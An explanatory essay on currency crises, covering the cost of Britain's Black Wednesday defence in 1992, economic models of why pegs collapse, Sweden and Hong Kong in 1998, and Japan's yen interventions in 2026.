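When the Bank sold marks, it received pounds in return, so it lost money only to the extent that the pound then fell. At the floor, the Bank paid 2,778 marks for £1,000. Buying those marks back at the end of September would have cost about £1,107, a loss of £107. Newspapers at the time and since have often confused the reserves Britain spent with the money it lost.

The Bank sold $22 billion on Black Wednesday alone. Over August and September together it sold almost $40 billion, according to The Herald. Britain's reserves, minus what it had borrowed or promised to deliver later, fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion. The official figures at the time showed a fall of only $2 billion, partly because the government kept a secret book of forward contracts (agreements to exchange currencies at a later date). Chokepoint authority is supposed to let officials see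 what passes through, but here it also let them hide the state of their own reserves.

The Treasury estimated the cost at £3.3 billion. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, officials compared the reserves with what they would have been worth if Britain had never intervened, so the figure counts gains that Britain missed. Suppose a country holds $20 billion when a pound costs $2, making its reserves worth £10 billion. If the pound falls to $1.60, the same dollars are worth £12.5 billion. A government that had sold them all for pounds just before the fall would still have £10 billion, an opportunity cost of £2.5 billion.

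The estimated cost of the intervention depends on the dates chosen. The £3.3 billion figure is based on the value of the reserves in February 1994. Another minute, the Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993.

Treasury papers also record a loss of £800 million in reserves from supporting the pound between April and September 1992. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* seems to have added this to the £3.3 billion to get its headline figure. That probably counts some losses twice, since the £3.3 billion comes from a comparison with no intervention, which already includes losses on the trades.

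Soros made an estimated $1 billion by borrowing heavily to bet that the pound would be devalued. Many others also sold pounds, and the Bank of England was not the only buyer, so his profit doesn't measure the total gain to traders or the cost to Britain.

### How France held on, and the wider bands of 1993

The pressure moved to the French franc the day after sterling left. Between 17 and 25 September the Bank of France spent about $35 billion supporting it, roughly 50% more than Britain had spent on Black Wednesday. French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty on 20 September with only 51% in favour, and investors kept selling francs. The Bank of France spent $10.9 billion on 22 September alone. The next day it raised a key interest rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the German authorities openly bought francs and declared their support for the exchange rate.

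The franc recovered, and over the next 23 trading days the Bank of France bought back almost exactly the reserves it had sold. Naef calculates a French profit of about 1 billion francs. However, the purchases behind that calculation come to about 72 billion francs, or some $15 billion at his exchange rate, so they cannot account for the full $35 billion. The recovered reserves are better evidence of success than the profit.

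France had several advantages over Britain in defending its currency. Its government wanted monetary union for its own sake and would accept more pain for it, and Germany could hardly build a single currency without France. French officials had also learned from Britain's experience and decided beforehand how far they would go to defend the franc. Sir Nigel Wicks, a senior Treasury official, admitted in 1994 that the British had never asked themselves how much they would spend before giving up, though he doubted that asking would have changed much before the morning of 16 September.

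The victory lasted less than a year. In July 1993 France wanted lower interest rates to fight unemployment, and traders learned that French and German officials could not agree on them. On 29 July the Bundesbank left its discount rate unchanged. It spent about DM47 billion supporting the franc that day and the next, but this was not enough. On 2 August European governments widened the ERM's bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the central rate for nearly all members. The franc kept its official central rate, but the wider band allowed it to lose more value than sterling had in September 1992 while remaining within the ERM's limits.

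German support was therefore worth a great deal in 1992, but it was not unconditional or always enough.

### Why sterling fell

Naef describes the crisis as a case of markets overpowering the state. He notes that worldwide currency trading had reached $880 billion a day, 39 times what Britain spent defending the pound on Black Wednesday. Most of that trading was not a bet against the pound, and France faced the same market a day later. The size of the market made both countries' defences expensive, but it cannot explain why only Britain's failed.

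The government's hesitation explains more of the difference. Traders could see that ministers did not want to raise mortgage payments in a recession, and the missed announcement at 9.45 confirmed it. On this view, a bold rise in rates early that morning, or in August, might have persuaded traders that Britain meant to stay in the mechanism.

The Bank's own account casts doubt on this, arguing that traders would not have believed in higher rates because such rates were plainly wrong for the British economy. A higher rate also does little to deter a trader who expects a devaluation within days. Borrowing pounds for a week at 15% a year costs about 0.3%, which is small compared with a possible 10% gain. Sweden raised one of its rates to 500% that same day and still abandoned its peg in November. An earlier rise might have delayed Britain's exit until the French vote, but ministers would then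 have had to keep rates high, and traders doubted they would.

British ministers blamed the Bundesbank. It bought £809 million of sterling on Black Wednesday, and Leigh-Pemberton complained to Schlesinger afterwards that all of it had been for Britain's account. The Bundesbank helped France more generously a week later, which shows that it could have done more for Britain. But its duty was to control German inflation, and Britain's defence of sterling had depended partly on the hope that it would put British needs first.

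Schlesinger's remarks clearly affected the timing. The pound went from moderate pressure to collapse in the hours after news agencies reported them, and Naef finds no written record of any other event that could have caused it. To test how much the remarks mattered, he removed the data after 15 September from his index of pressure on sterling and used a statistical model to forecast the index for twelve days. The model used the dollar–mark exchange rate, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the pressure on France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. It predicted substantial pressure on sterling, but far less than occurred. Naef infers that without the remarks Britain would not have left the ERM at that point.

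He is right to urge caution about this exercise. The model was fitted to months of 1992 when sterling was not in crisis, so it had little basis for predicting one. Almost any event on the evening of 15 September would have looked decisive by this test. The model also used the pressure on other currencies after the remarks, though the remarks and Britain's exit had helped create that pressure. Lamont and Leigh-Pemberton had planned their defence at 6.45 pm on Tuesday, apparently before they knew of the interview. The remarks probably explain why the attack came on Wednesday, but not why a few sentences were enough to start it.

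The pound may simply have been overvalued. Its fall to DM2.51 within two weeks fits this view, although currencies often fall too far in a panic. Treasury officials who examined the exit rejected the claim that Britain had joined at the wrong rate. Yet according to the released papers, officials might have delayed entry or arranged a significantly lower rate if they had known how wrong their 1990 economic forecasts were.

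The evidence suggests that the underlying weakness was a conflict between the peg and the British economy. German interest rates and the weak dollar meant that keeping the peg hurt the economy, and the government was visibly reluctant to accept that harm. The French vote gave traders a deadline, Schlesinger's remarks gave them a reason to act before it, and the market was large enough for them to sell sterling faster than the Bank could comfortably buy it.

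### Whether losing was harmful

The government's defeat quickly brought relief to borrowers. At 9.30 on Thursday morning the minimum lending rate went back to 10%, and the Bank signalled a further one-percentage-point cut later that month. In October the government replaced the peg with an inflation target. *The Exchange Rate* (2005), a Treasury letter written after the exit, called the devaluation "a blessing in disguise". Lamont (2012) says that by 1993 the economy had already grown past its pre-recession peak. On this view, traders had forced the government to correct an error it would not correct by itself.

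Joining the ERM may not have been a mistake, despite the recovery that followed Britain's exit. Lamont points out that inflation had fallen from double figures to under 2% soon after Britain left, and he doubts that the government would have kept interest rates high enough without the ERM. Sir Alan Budd, in *Black Wednesday*, argues that membership was a necessary step towards the successful arrangements that followed. If they are right, the peg had served its purpose by 1992 and the government's mistake was keeping it too long.

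Other countries had a harder time than Britain. Eichengreen's *The EMS Crisis in Retrospect* finds that the 1992–93 crisis affected output as much like an emerging-market crisis as like the milder crises typical of industrial countries. Traders also attacked the French franc in September 1992, but it soon recovered, so an attack does not prove that a policy is wrong.

Losing to the markets did less harm in Britain partly because the government still had its own currency and could manage the economy by setting interest rates to suit conditions at home. The political damage lasted longer. The Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence, and they lost the general election in 1997. The Treasury papers suggest that ministers would have done better to leave the mechanism as soon as the crisis broke that Wednesday. At 9 am the Bank had spent less than a tenth of what it would spend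 by the close.

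## Why a currency peg can fall while the central bank still has means to defend it

When Britain gave up its peg on 16 September 1992, the rise in interest rates to 15% had yet to take effect, and the government could still have tried to borrow more marks. Governments often abandon pegs while they still have means to defend them, and economists have three main models of why. In the oldest, a government deficit slowly drains the reserves, and traders buy up what is left before it runs out. In another, the government could keep the peg but decides that doing so would cause too much harm, partly because traders expect it to give up. In the third, the outcome depends on what traders believe about one another.

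### Traders who won't wait for the reserves to run out

*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a standard crisis in which a country's reserves decline gradually, and then traders suddenly buy everything that is left, generally well before the reserves would otherwise have run out. Flood and Garber published a simpler version of his model in 1984.

Suppose the government spends more than it collects in taxes, and the central bank covers the difference by creating crowns to buy government bonds. Economists call these crowns domestic credit. Together with the crowns issued in exchange for foreign reserves, they make up the money base, which consists of banknotes and settlement balances. At a fixed exchange rate, people want to hold only a limited number of crowns. They exchange the surplus for dollars at the central bank, so every new crown of domestic credit reduces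 the bank's reserves by a crown's worth. As Flood and Kramer (1996) explain, the peg must then eventually collapse, and the main question is how it will collapse.

If everyone can see what is coming, the attack happens at

T = (ē − b₀)/μ − η.

T is the number of years from the start, ē is the natural logarithm of the pegged exchange rate in crowns per dollar, b₀ is the logarithm of domestic credit at the start, and μ is the growth rate of domestic credit. η measures how strongly interest rates affect the demand for money. When η is 0.5, a rise of 10 percentage points in interest rates makes people want to hold about 5% fewer crowns. In *Currency Crisis Models*, Danielsson (2013) derives the formula by setting the foreign price level to one and the foreign interest rate to zero. The logarithm of the money base then equals ē while the peg lasts, so ē − b₀ is the logarithm of the ratio of the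 money base to domestic credit at the start.

Suppose domestic credit starts at 80% of the money base and grows by 10% a year, and η is 0.5. Without an attack, the reserves would run out after ln(1/0.8)/0.10 = 2.23 years. Subtracting η puts the attack at about 1.7 years. By then domestic credit has grown to about 95% of the money base, and traders buy all the remaining reserves, worth about 5% of the base, at once.

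Suppose the peg is two crowns to the dollar. If traders waited the full 2.23 years for the reserves to run out, the price of a dollar would then jump to 2.10 crowns, and anyone who had bought dollars the day before would make 5% overnight. Each trader would therefore try to buy slightly earlier than the others. But if they emptied the reserves on the first day, the money base would shrink by a fifth and the crown would rise, leaving them with dollars worth only 1.68 crowns each. If they empty the reserves after 1.73 years, the dollar stays at exactly two crowns, so no trader gains by buying sooner or later.

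The last of the reserves disappears all at once because the crown will lose about 10% of its value a year once it floats. Interest rates on crowns rise to match, so people want to hold 5% fewer of them, and they sell the extra crowns to the central bank for its remaining dollars.

Larger reserves only delay the attack. If reserves started at 40% of the money base, the attack would come after 4.6 years, and traders would again take reserves worth about 5% of the base. In this model, the government's deficit makes the collapse certain, and traders choose when it happens. The central bank loses the peg despite keeping its legal powers, because nobody with authority over the budget reduces the deficit.

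Danielsson treats Argentina as a classic case. In 1991 it fixed the peso at one dollar under a currency board, an arrangement meant to keep the authorities from issuing pesos without dollars to back them. Budget deficits persisted. The country fell into recession in 1999, defaulted in December 2001 and abandoned the peg the next month. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos. Argentina got into trouble largely by borrowing, much of it in dollars, whereas the government in Krugman's model prints money, so the case supports his point about budgets better than it supports the formula.

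Krugman also assumes, unrealistically, that the central bank keeps creating domestic credit at the same rate while traders empty its reserves. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, points out that a central bank short only of reserves could sell some of its domestic bonds to attract foreign currency. A government with healthy finances could also borrow enough to buy back much of the money base. If it doesn't, the reason must be something other than a lack of reserves.

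Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, raise a different problem: central banks usually sterilise their intervention, meaning they replace the money they take in when they sell reserves. In the example, the attack causes no jump in the exchange rate only because 5% of the crowns disappear. If the central bank put them back, the crown would have to fall at once, and traders who foresaw this would attack earlier. Flood and colleagues conclude that the standard model offers no guidance on recent attacks, and discuss the Mexican peso's collapse in December 1994.

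### A government that could hold on but may not want to

Obstfeld starts with the choices Krugman left out. A government under attack can borrow reserves, raise interest rates, cut its own borrowing or restrict the movement of capital. Any of these might save the peg if taken far enough, but all of them do harm. The government weighs that harm against the benefit of keeping the peg, and the amount of harm depends partly on what traders expect the government to do.

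Danielsson uses a simple version of this idea, taken from a textbook by Copeland. Leaving out the weights he attaches to each term, the cost of defending the peg is

L = (x + d)²,

where x is the percentage by which the government would like its currency to fall, perhaps to reduce unemployment, and d is the percentage fall that traders expect. A larger d makes the defence more expensive because investors demand higher interest rates before they will hold the currency. Giving up the peg has a fixed cost, Q, which covers political embarrassment and lost credibility.

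Suppose Q is 36 and the government would like a devaluation of 4%. If traders expect it to defend the peg, d is zero and the defence costs 16, which is less than Q, so it defends. If they expect a 4% devaluation, the defence costs 64, which is more than Q, so it devalues. Traders are right in both cases, although the economy and the reserves are the same. Expectations change the outcome only when x, the devaluation the government would like, is between 3% and 6%. Below 3% the government defends the peg even if traders expect it to devalue, and above 6% it devalues even if they expect it to defend.

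Investors' expectations can make a peg more expensive to defend by raising the interest on government debt. Suppose a government must refinance 100 billion crowns of debt for another year. If investors trust the peg and accept 5% interest, the government will owe 105 billion. If they expect the price of foreign currency to rise by 20%, they will want about 26%, and it will owe 126 billion. If the government then keeps the peg, it must pay the extra 21 billion in crowns that have not lost value, whereas devaluing would shrink the debt in real terms.

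Long-term debt gives some protection, because the government has less to refinance at panic rates. Borrowing in foreign currency can also help, since a devaluation doesn't shrink that debt. But Obstfeld shows that a little foreign borrowing can be worse than none. It leaves less domestic debt for a devaluation to shrink, so a government that still wants relief needs a larger devaluation.

Expectations can also work through wages. If workers expect a devaluation to push up prices, they ask for higher pay in advance. If the government then keeps the peg, exporters face higher wages without a cheaper currency, and unemployment rises. In Obstfeld's numerical example, random shocks hit output and the government devalues only when a shock is bad enough. The same economy has two possible outcomes. The government devalues after about a third of the possible shocks if traders mostly trust the peg,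 and after about nine-tenths of them if they don't.

The government would do better if it could bind itself to defend the peg, because traders would then have no reason to expect a devaluation and the peg would be easy to defend. One way to try is to make devaluation more harmful to the government. If Q, its loss from devaluing, were 100 instead of 36, the government in the example would keep the peg even under attack. *Currency Crisis* (Christiano, 2006) describes how Mexico tried this in 1994 by borrowing in dollars, which made a devaluation more expensive for the government. The peso collapsed that December anyway, and Mexico then had to repay those dollars with pesos that were worth less.

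Obstfeld could not explain what makes traders move from one set of expectations to another. He asked why Black Wednesday had not been Black Tuesday or Black Thursday, and admitted that economists had little idea. Krugman had resisted the view that crises could be self-fulfilling, but after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 he wrote in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999) that "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right".

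### What traders believe about one another

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) argues that the two possible outcomes come from an unrealistic assumption about information. In its model, too, the government weighs the cost of defending a peg against the value of keeping it. Some pegs are so weak that the government would drop them even without an attack. Others are so close to the right exchange rate that a trader would not recover the cost of attacking them. Pegs in between are "ripe for attack" and fall only if enough traders sell.

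If every trader knows exactly how strong such a peg is, and knows that all the others know it too, the peg could either hold or fall. Morris and Shin instead assume that each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the peg's strength. Everyone may then know that the peg is sound without being sure that everyone else knows it. With this small change, only one outcome is possible at each level of strength.

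Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a simple game of this kind as the starting point for their study of AI traders. It applies to any run, including a run on a currency. Each investor chooses to run or stay. The peg's strength, θ, is the share of investors whose flight it can withstand, so a peg with θ = 0.35 survives if fewer than 35% of them run. Running earns nothing. Staying costs c, for instance in financing, and pays b if the peg survives. When the investors' private estimates are only slightly inaccurate, nearly all of them run if θ is below

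θ* = c/b,

and nearly all of them stay if it is above.

If b is 10 and c is 4, the threshold is 0.4. A peg with strength 0.35 could withstand a run by a third of its investors, but nearly all of them run and it falls. At 0.45, nearly all stay and it survives. If c, the cost of staying, then rises from 4 to 6, the threshold becomes 0.6. A peg with strength 0.5, which was safe before, now falls even though the central bank has the same reserves.

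The formula comes from the case of an investor who is undecided between running and staying. She can't tell whether her estimate is higher or lower than other people's, so any share of them running, from none to all, looks equally likely to her. At the threshold of 0.4, she therefore sees a 40% chance that fewer than 40% will run, and staying has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0.

Only one outcome is possible because the reasoning spreads inward from the extremes. An investor with a very pessimistic estimate expects the peg to fail whatever others do, so she sells the currency. An investor with a slightly better estimate realises that a few others have probably seen very pessimistic ones and will sell, which is enough to make her sell too. The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting with investors who hold because they think the peg could survive any attack, and the two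 chains meet at the threshold. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, use this step-by-step elimination to extend the result to many other patterns of error in the estimates, and show that it also holds when traders might react to irrelevant events.

Danielsson shows that the undecided investor remains just as unsure how many others will run, however accurate private estimates become. Public news is different, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. He argues that such news makes an attack more likely when a peg is weak and less likely when it is strong. This may help explain why Schlesinger's remarks on the evening before Black Wednesday did so much damage. Many traders already doubted the pound, but once the story was on the news wires, each could assume that the others had read it.

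Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, object that Morris and Shin hold interest rates fixed during the attack. In practice, rates jump when investors leave, and everyone can see them. A higher rate rewards people for holding the currency, but it can also make a devaluation more likely and so drive them away. Hellwig and colleagues find that two outcomes are possible again if high interest rates force the central bank to abandon the peg. The same can happen if it abandons the peg because it has lost reserves, provided the supply of domestic bonds responds strongly enough to interest rates and random changes in that supply are small. Private information alone therefore doesn't guarantee a single outcome.

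### Why a rate rise is weak against a devaluation expected tomorrow

If traders see an even chance that a currency will fall by 10% tomorrow, they expect to lose 5% on average by holding it overnight. To offset that loss, interest would have to pay 5% in one day, or 1,825% a year ignoring compounding. Raising the annual rate by five percentage points, a large increase by ordinary standards, adds only about 0.014% a day.

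If the same even chance of devaluation were spread over a year, five extra percentage points of interest would offset it. Christiano calculates that a month would require 60 points, and for a week the figure is 260. Higher rates can therefore protect a currency against doubts about the distant future, but they do little once traders expect a devaluation soon.

Very high interest rates can still deter an attack if traders expect them to last. Danielsson solves the run-or-stay game from the attacker's side, measuring the cost of an attack as a fraction, t, of the profit if it succeeds. The peg then survives only if it can withstand an attack by a share 1 − t of all traders. For a trader who borrows for a week at 15% a year and hopes to gain 10%, t is about 0.03, so the peg must be able to withstand an attack by 97% of traders. At 500% a year, the week's borrowing costs 9.6%, and the peg needs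 to withstand an attack by only 4%.

This calculation leaves out the harm that high rates do to the country itself. Christiano uses the example of a bank with 100 in long-term loans that earn 5%, funded by 90 in deposits and 10 of its owners' money. If it has to pay 10% on the deposits, it pays out 9 a year and still earns 5. At an annual rate of 500%, it would lose the owners' money in just over eight days if it had to refinance all its deposits every night. Few banks are that exposed, but the example suggests why traders doubt that a government will keep such a rate for long, since its own banks and borrowers may fail before the traders give up.

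### Sweden in September and November 1992

Sweden pegged the krona to the European Currency Unit in May 1991 without joining the Exchange Rate Mechanism. A year later it was in recession. Unemployment, which had averaged 2.4% from 1982 to 1991, rose to 5.3% in 1992. The government's budget swung from surplus to a deficit of 7.1% of national income, and the banks were in trouble. The government kept the peg largely to protect its credibility on inflation and show that it was ready to join the European Community.

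Finland let its currency float on 8 September, and traders then began selling the krona. By 16 September the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, had raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year, or about 1.4% a day. That was enough to offset a one-in-seven chance that the krona would fall 10% the next day, but far too little to offset an even chance. The Riksbank also sold foreign currency, some of it borrowed.

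The krona's peg held, interest rates came down, and the Riksbank rebuilt its reserves. However, the market calmed down only after Sweden's politicians had agreed to cut public spending, so the 500% rate was not the only reason the peg held. It may have given the politicians time to reach a deal.

When traders attacked the krona again in November, the Riksbank raised rates only modestly and relied mostly on selling foreign currency. Obstfeld reports that it sold more than 160 billion kronor's worth in six days. Sweden let the krona float on 19 November.

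Sweden was arguably able to keep defending its peg after its reserves, net of debt, had fallen below zero, so the peg did not fall simply because reserves ran out, as in Krugman's model. By the end of November, the Riksbank's foreign reserves and its forward contracts roughly cancelled out. But the National Debt Office, another part of the Swedish state, had borrowed much of the foreign currency on the Riksbank's behalf. If that debt counts, Sweden's reserves were below zero.

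Obstfeld's explanation is that keeping the peg had become less worthwhile. Swedish borrowers and banks had already suffered through September and were reluctant to endure more. Britain and Italy had left the Exchange Rate Mechanism and Spain had devalued, so Sweden could now give up its peg with less embarrassment. In the example above, Q had fallen. This explanation is persuasive, but it is easier to see in hindsight. If Sweden had held on in November, the same facts could have explained its determination, since it had already endured so much to keep the peg.

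### What evidence could separate the models

Krugman's model is the easiest to test because it implies that domestic credit grows and reserves drain before an attack. This didn't happen in Sweden. Its reserves were flat or rising slightly until early June 1992, and only a little lower by early August. The heavy losses came during the attacks.

Interest rates provide another test. In a version of Flood and Garber's model where domestic credit grows unpredictably, a collapse becomes more likely as reserves shrink, and investors demand higher rates. Obstfeld calculated what a German investor would have earned by repeatedly making one-month deposits in Swedish kronor from June 1991 to December 1992. Measured in marks, the return was slightly below zero, compared with 9.7% a year on mark deposits. He takes this as a sign that markets hardly expected the crisis. This evidence is weaker than it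 looks, because investors who correctly saw a 10% chance of a large devaluation, and were fairly compensated for it, would still lose heavily in the one case in ten when it happened.

If a government had been financing itself by printing money, high inflation should follow the fall of its peg. Britain's inflation stayed low after it left the Exchange Rate Mechanism. Christiano notes that the Asian countries hit by crises in 1997 did not have rapid money growth before or afterwards, although traders may have feared that their governments would print money to rescue failing banks. A crisis can also frighten a government into better policies, in which case low inflation afterwards is weak evidence about the policies in place when traders attacked the peg.

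Obstfeld's model is much harder to tell apart from Morris and Shin's. Danielsson observes that attacks mostly come after a country's economy has weakened, and that in 1992 the weakest countries were the first to leave the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. Morris and Shin's threshold would produce this pattern, but so would Obstfeld's model, in which a government with little desire to devalue can ignore the traders. The decisive evidence would be two equally strong pegs, one of which fell while the other survived. But a peg's strength depends partly on how much pain the government is willing to bear, which nobody can measure in advance, so if one peg falls, a researcher can always conclude that its government was less determined.

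A change in the cost of attacking would be a better test. Morris and Shin predict that cheaper trading, or more money ready to move at short notice, makes attacks more likely even if the peg is as strong as before. A researcher could compare attacks before and after a tax on currency trades, although governments are most likely to introduce such taxes when they already fear an attack. Traders in the model make only one decision, so the model can't explain why some pegs lasted until 1992 when Morris and Shin believe they had been ripe for attack for at least two years.

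## Whether size decides: official intervention against market turnover, 1952 to 2026

A popular account of 1992 is that currency markets had outgrown the governments trying to resist them. Naef writes that the Bank of England could still overpower the market in 1952, but that by 1992 foreign exchange markets "had just become too big". He also blames Britain's weak commitment to its peg, a separate explanation. If size decides the outcome, official purchases should succeed when they are large relative to turnover (the gross value traded over a period) and fail when they are small.

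The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has surveyed currency turnover every three years since 1986. The BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) reports turnover of $9.6 trillion a day, about eleven times the 1992 figure. Japan made its largest purchase of its own currency on 30 July 2026, buying 7.98 trillion yen (about $50 billion), according to finance ministry data in Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026).

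| Episode | Official purchases | Average daily turnover | Purchases per day as a share of turnover | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1952 | No comparable figure | No survey yet | Unknown | Peg held |
| Britain, 16 September 1992 | $22 billion | $880 billion, all currencies | 2.5% | Peg fell |
| Hong Kong, 14–28 August 1998 | HK$118 billion of shares over ten trading days | About HK$7 billion, local shares | About 170% | Share prices rose, peg held |
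| Japan, 30 July 2026 | 7.98 trillion yen | $9.6 trillion, all currencies | 0.5% | Yen rose |

Britain spent five times as large a share of market turnover as Japan did, but its intervention failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Britain, unlike Japan, had promised to hold a particular exchange rate. However, France had made the same kind of promise and kept it that month.

The success of 1952 is also weak evidence that size matters. Britain's gold and dollar reserves were small, having fallen to about $1.7 billion that spring. But British residents needed official permission to buy foreign currency, and London's foreign exchange market had reopened only the previous December. Most people who held pounds could not legally sell them for dollars. Abolishing these controls in 1979 greatly increased the number of people who could bet against the pound, regardless of trading volume.

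### What turnover counts

Suppose a bank swaps $100 million for yen today and agrees to reverse the trade tomorrow. If it does this on each of 20 working days, it adds $2 billion to the month's turnover without creating lasting demand for either currency. Such foreign exchange swaps made up 42% of turnover in the BIS survey. Companies and investors use them mainly to borrow one currency against another or to protect against exchange-rate changes. Spot trades, which exchange currencies almost immediately, came to $3 trillion a day, or 31% of turnover.

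Even spot turnover is much larger than the demand behind it. When an exporter sells dollars to a dealer, the dealer may sell them to a second dealer, who sells them to a third, and the survey counts each sale. Trades between dealers accounted for 46% of all turnover, and hedge funds and specialist trading firms accounted for 8%. About 13% came from trades that only moved risk within banks or consolidated existing contracts. April 2025 was also an unusually busy month because American tariff announcements had unsettled the markets.

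The ratio therefore depends heavily on which market is counted. Japan's $50 billion was 0.5% of a day's trading in all currencies, but 3% of trading in yen, which was on one side of 16.8% of trades, or about $1.6 trillion a day. If spot trades were as common in yen as in other currencies, the purchase was about 10% of spot trading in yen. The Bank of Japan's daily bulletin, *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026), recorded only $2.1 billion of spot trades between dollars and yen in the brokered Tokyo market on 1 December, along with $77.3 billion of swaps and forward contracts. Japan's purchase was more than 23 times as large as that day's spot trading. Counting only trades in pounds raises Britain's figure too. Sterling was on one side of about 14% of trades in 1992, so the Bank of England bought the equivalent of about 18% of a normal day's trading in pounds.

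Net demand moves a price. A simple way to write this is

Δp ≈ λ(I − N),

where Δp is the percentage change in the currency's value, I is official purchases, and N is the amount that private traders together want to sell, minus what others want to buy, at the current price. λ measures how far the price moves for each unit of unmatched buying or selling. Suppose λ is 0.5% per trillion yen and private traders want to sell 3 trillion yen on balance. The yen falls by 1.5% if the government does nothing, stays where it is if the government buys 3 trillion, and rises by 2.5% if it buys 8 trillion. It makes no direct difference whether everyone else traded 50 trillion yen or 250 trillion among themselves.

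Turnover still has an indirect effect. A busy market usually has more dealers willing to take the other side of a trade, which makes λ smaller, so moving the price takes more money. Easy borrowing also allows N to become very large, because traders can sell a currency they don't own. This matters most for a peg, because the price cannot fall at the floor and official purchases have to match N. N grows as traders become more confident of a devaluation, so reserves that easily cover one day's sales may fall far short the next day.

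### Hong Kong's share purchases

In August 1998 Hong Kong defended its currency peg by buying shares. It had a currency board, which kept the Hong Kong dollar at about 7.8 to the US dollar. When traders sold Hong Kong dollars, the banks' settlement balances shrank and interest rates rose automatically. The higher rates are supposed to discourage attacks, but hedge funds had found a way to profit from them. They first bet on a fall in share prices by selling futures contracts on the Hang Seng, the main share index, and then sold Hong Kong dollars. They would gain on the currency if the peg broke, and on the futures if it held and high interest rates pushed share prices down.

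Between 14 and 28 August, the authorities, whose reserves exceeded US$90 billion, bought HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) of shares, as well as index futures. The index rose by about 18%, causing losses for investors who had bet on a fall. On the last day, turnover reached a record HK$79 billion because investors rushed to sell to a government that was buying almost everything on offer. An intervention can therefore increase the turnover with which it is later compared.

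The authorities were larger relative to this market than any government is relative to the market for dollars. The supply of shares was limited, and the futures had an expiry date on which the hedge funds had to settle their bets. But the purchases alone did not end the pressure, and the index fell by 7% on the next trading day. In September the authorities changed the rules to make it easier for banks to borrow settlement balances, which reduced the effect of Hong Kong dollar sales on interest rates. Hong Kong also had good timing and some luck, because Russia's default in August and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in September forced speculators around the world to reduce their bets.

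### How often intervention succeeds

In 2019, Marcel Fratzscher and four co-authors published a much broader test, *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* They used daily data on official purchases and sales in 33 countries from 1995 to 2011, and grouped neighbouring days of intervention into episodes. Their measures of success included whether the currency moved in the direction the authorities wanted, whether an unwanted movement slowed, and, for countries that kept their currencies within narrow bands, whether the exchange rate stayed stable.

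Intervention succeeded more than 80% of the time on some of these measures. It worked well at smoothing exchange-rate movements and keeping currencies within narrow bands. Moving a floating currency to a different level was harder and generally required large purchases, which the authorities announced and supported with public statements.

The 80% success rate at slowing a fall means little unless it beats the rate for similar falls without intervention. Suppose a currency's weekly movements are pure chance, with a standard deviation of 1%, and it has just fallen by 1%. The following week's result will be better than that about 84% of the time even if nobody intervenes. Governments also choose when to act, and may wait until they expect to succeed. The conditions for moving a floating currency are more informative, because they suggest that both the amount and the message matter. They don't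 show how long the effect lasts, which turned out to be the main question for Japan in 2026.

### Japan's defence of the yen in 2026

Japan's finance ministry decides when to intervene, and the Bank of Japan carries out the trades. The bank's board separately sets the policy rate. Japan spent a record amount supporting the yen around the Golden Week holidays in late April and early May. Less than three months later, the yen had fallen to 163.99 per dollar, its weakest level in about 40 years.

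The ministry acted alone on 30 July, the day before a Bank of Japan policy decision. The Business Times' *Japan says three-day intervention lifted yen in summer* explains that this timing probably caught traders off guard, because earlier interventions had usually come after such decisions or after major economic news. Japan bought another 5.55 trillion yen on 31 July and 1.87 trillion on 3 August. The ministry disclosed the total of 15.4 trillion at the end of August but did not give the daily amounts until 9 November. Until then, traders had believed that it intervened on only two days.

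On 31 July the US Treasury joined in, the first US purchase of yen since 1998. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, seemed to be considering purchases of $5 billion to $10 billion, judging by a to-do list photographed at a cabinet meeting that day. The Treasury actually bought 79.4 billion yen, or $497 million, according to the New York Fed's report, described in CNA's *US Treasury bought yen in July*. That was about 1.4% of what Japan bought on the same day. The Treasury paid in euros from its Exchange Stabilization Fund.

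The yen strengthened from around 164 per dollar to around 155 between 30 July and 3 August, but how much the purchases contributed is hard to determine. On 30 July, news reports said that the New York Fed had been asking dealers for dollar–yen prices on the Treasury's behalf, a "rate check" that traders treat as a warning that intervention may follow. The yen rose 2.3% that day, and observers might have credited the warning because they did not know that Japan was making its largest purchase ever.

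Bessent wanted traders to consider more than the sum he had spent. He had worked for George Soros's firm when it bet against the pound in 1992. "I am the house now," he told an audience at Southern Methodist University, The Standard reported, and he invited people to bet against him if they wanted. He said he had a good idea of what the Bank of Japan and Japanese policymakers would do. However, a casino has the odds in its favour on every bet, and in this market interest rates favoured those betting against him.

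By the end of November, the Fed's policy rate was between 3.75% and 4%, while Japan's was 1.25%, according to *USD/JPY bleibt nahe 160*, an article on a German investment site. An investor who borrowed yen and held dollars would earn about 2.6% a year if the exchange rate didn't change. A fall from 164 to 155 yen per dollar in three trading days costs that investor 5.5%, or about two years' interest. That is enough to frighten investors away for a while, but those who think the chance of another such loss is below 47% a year will still expect to gain by returning, and dollars are cheaper after an intervention.

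The yen's summer gains did not last long. On 31 August it traded between 159.55 and 160.19 to the dollar, according to the Bank of Japan. An investor who had bought dollars at 160 and was able to hold them therefore broke even within a month.

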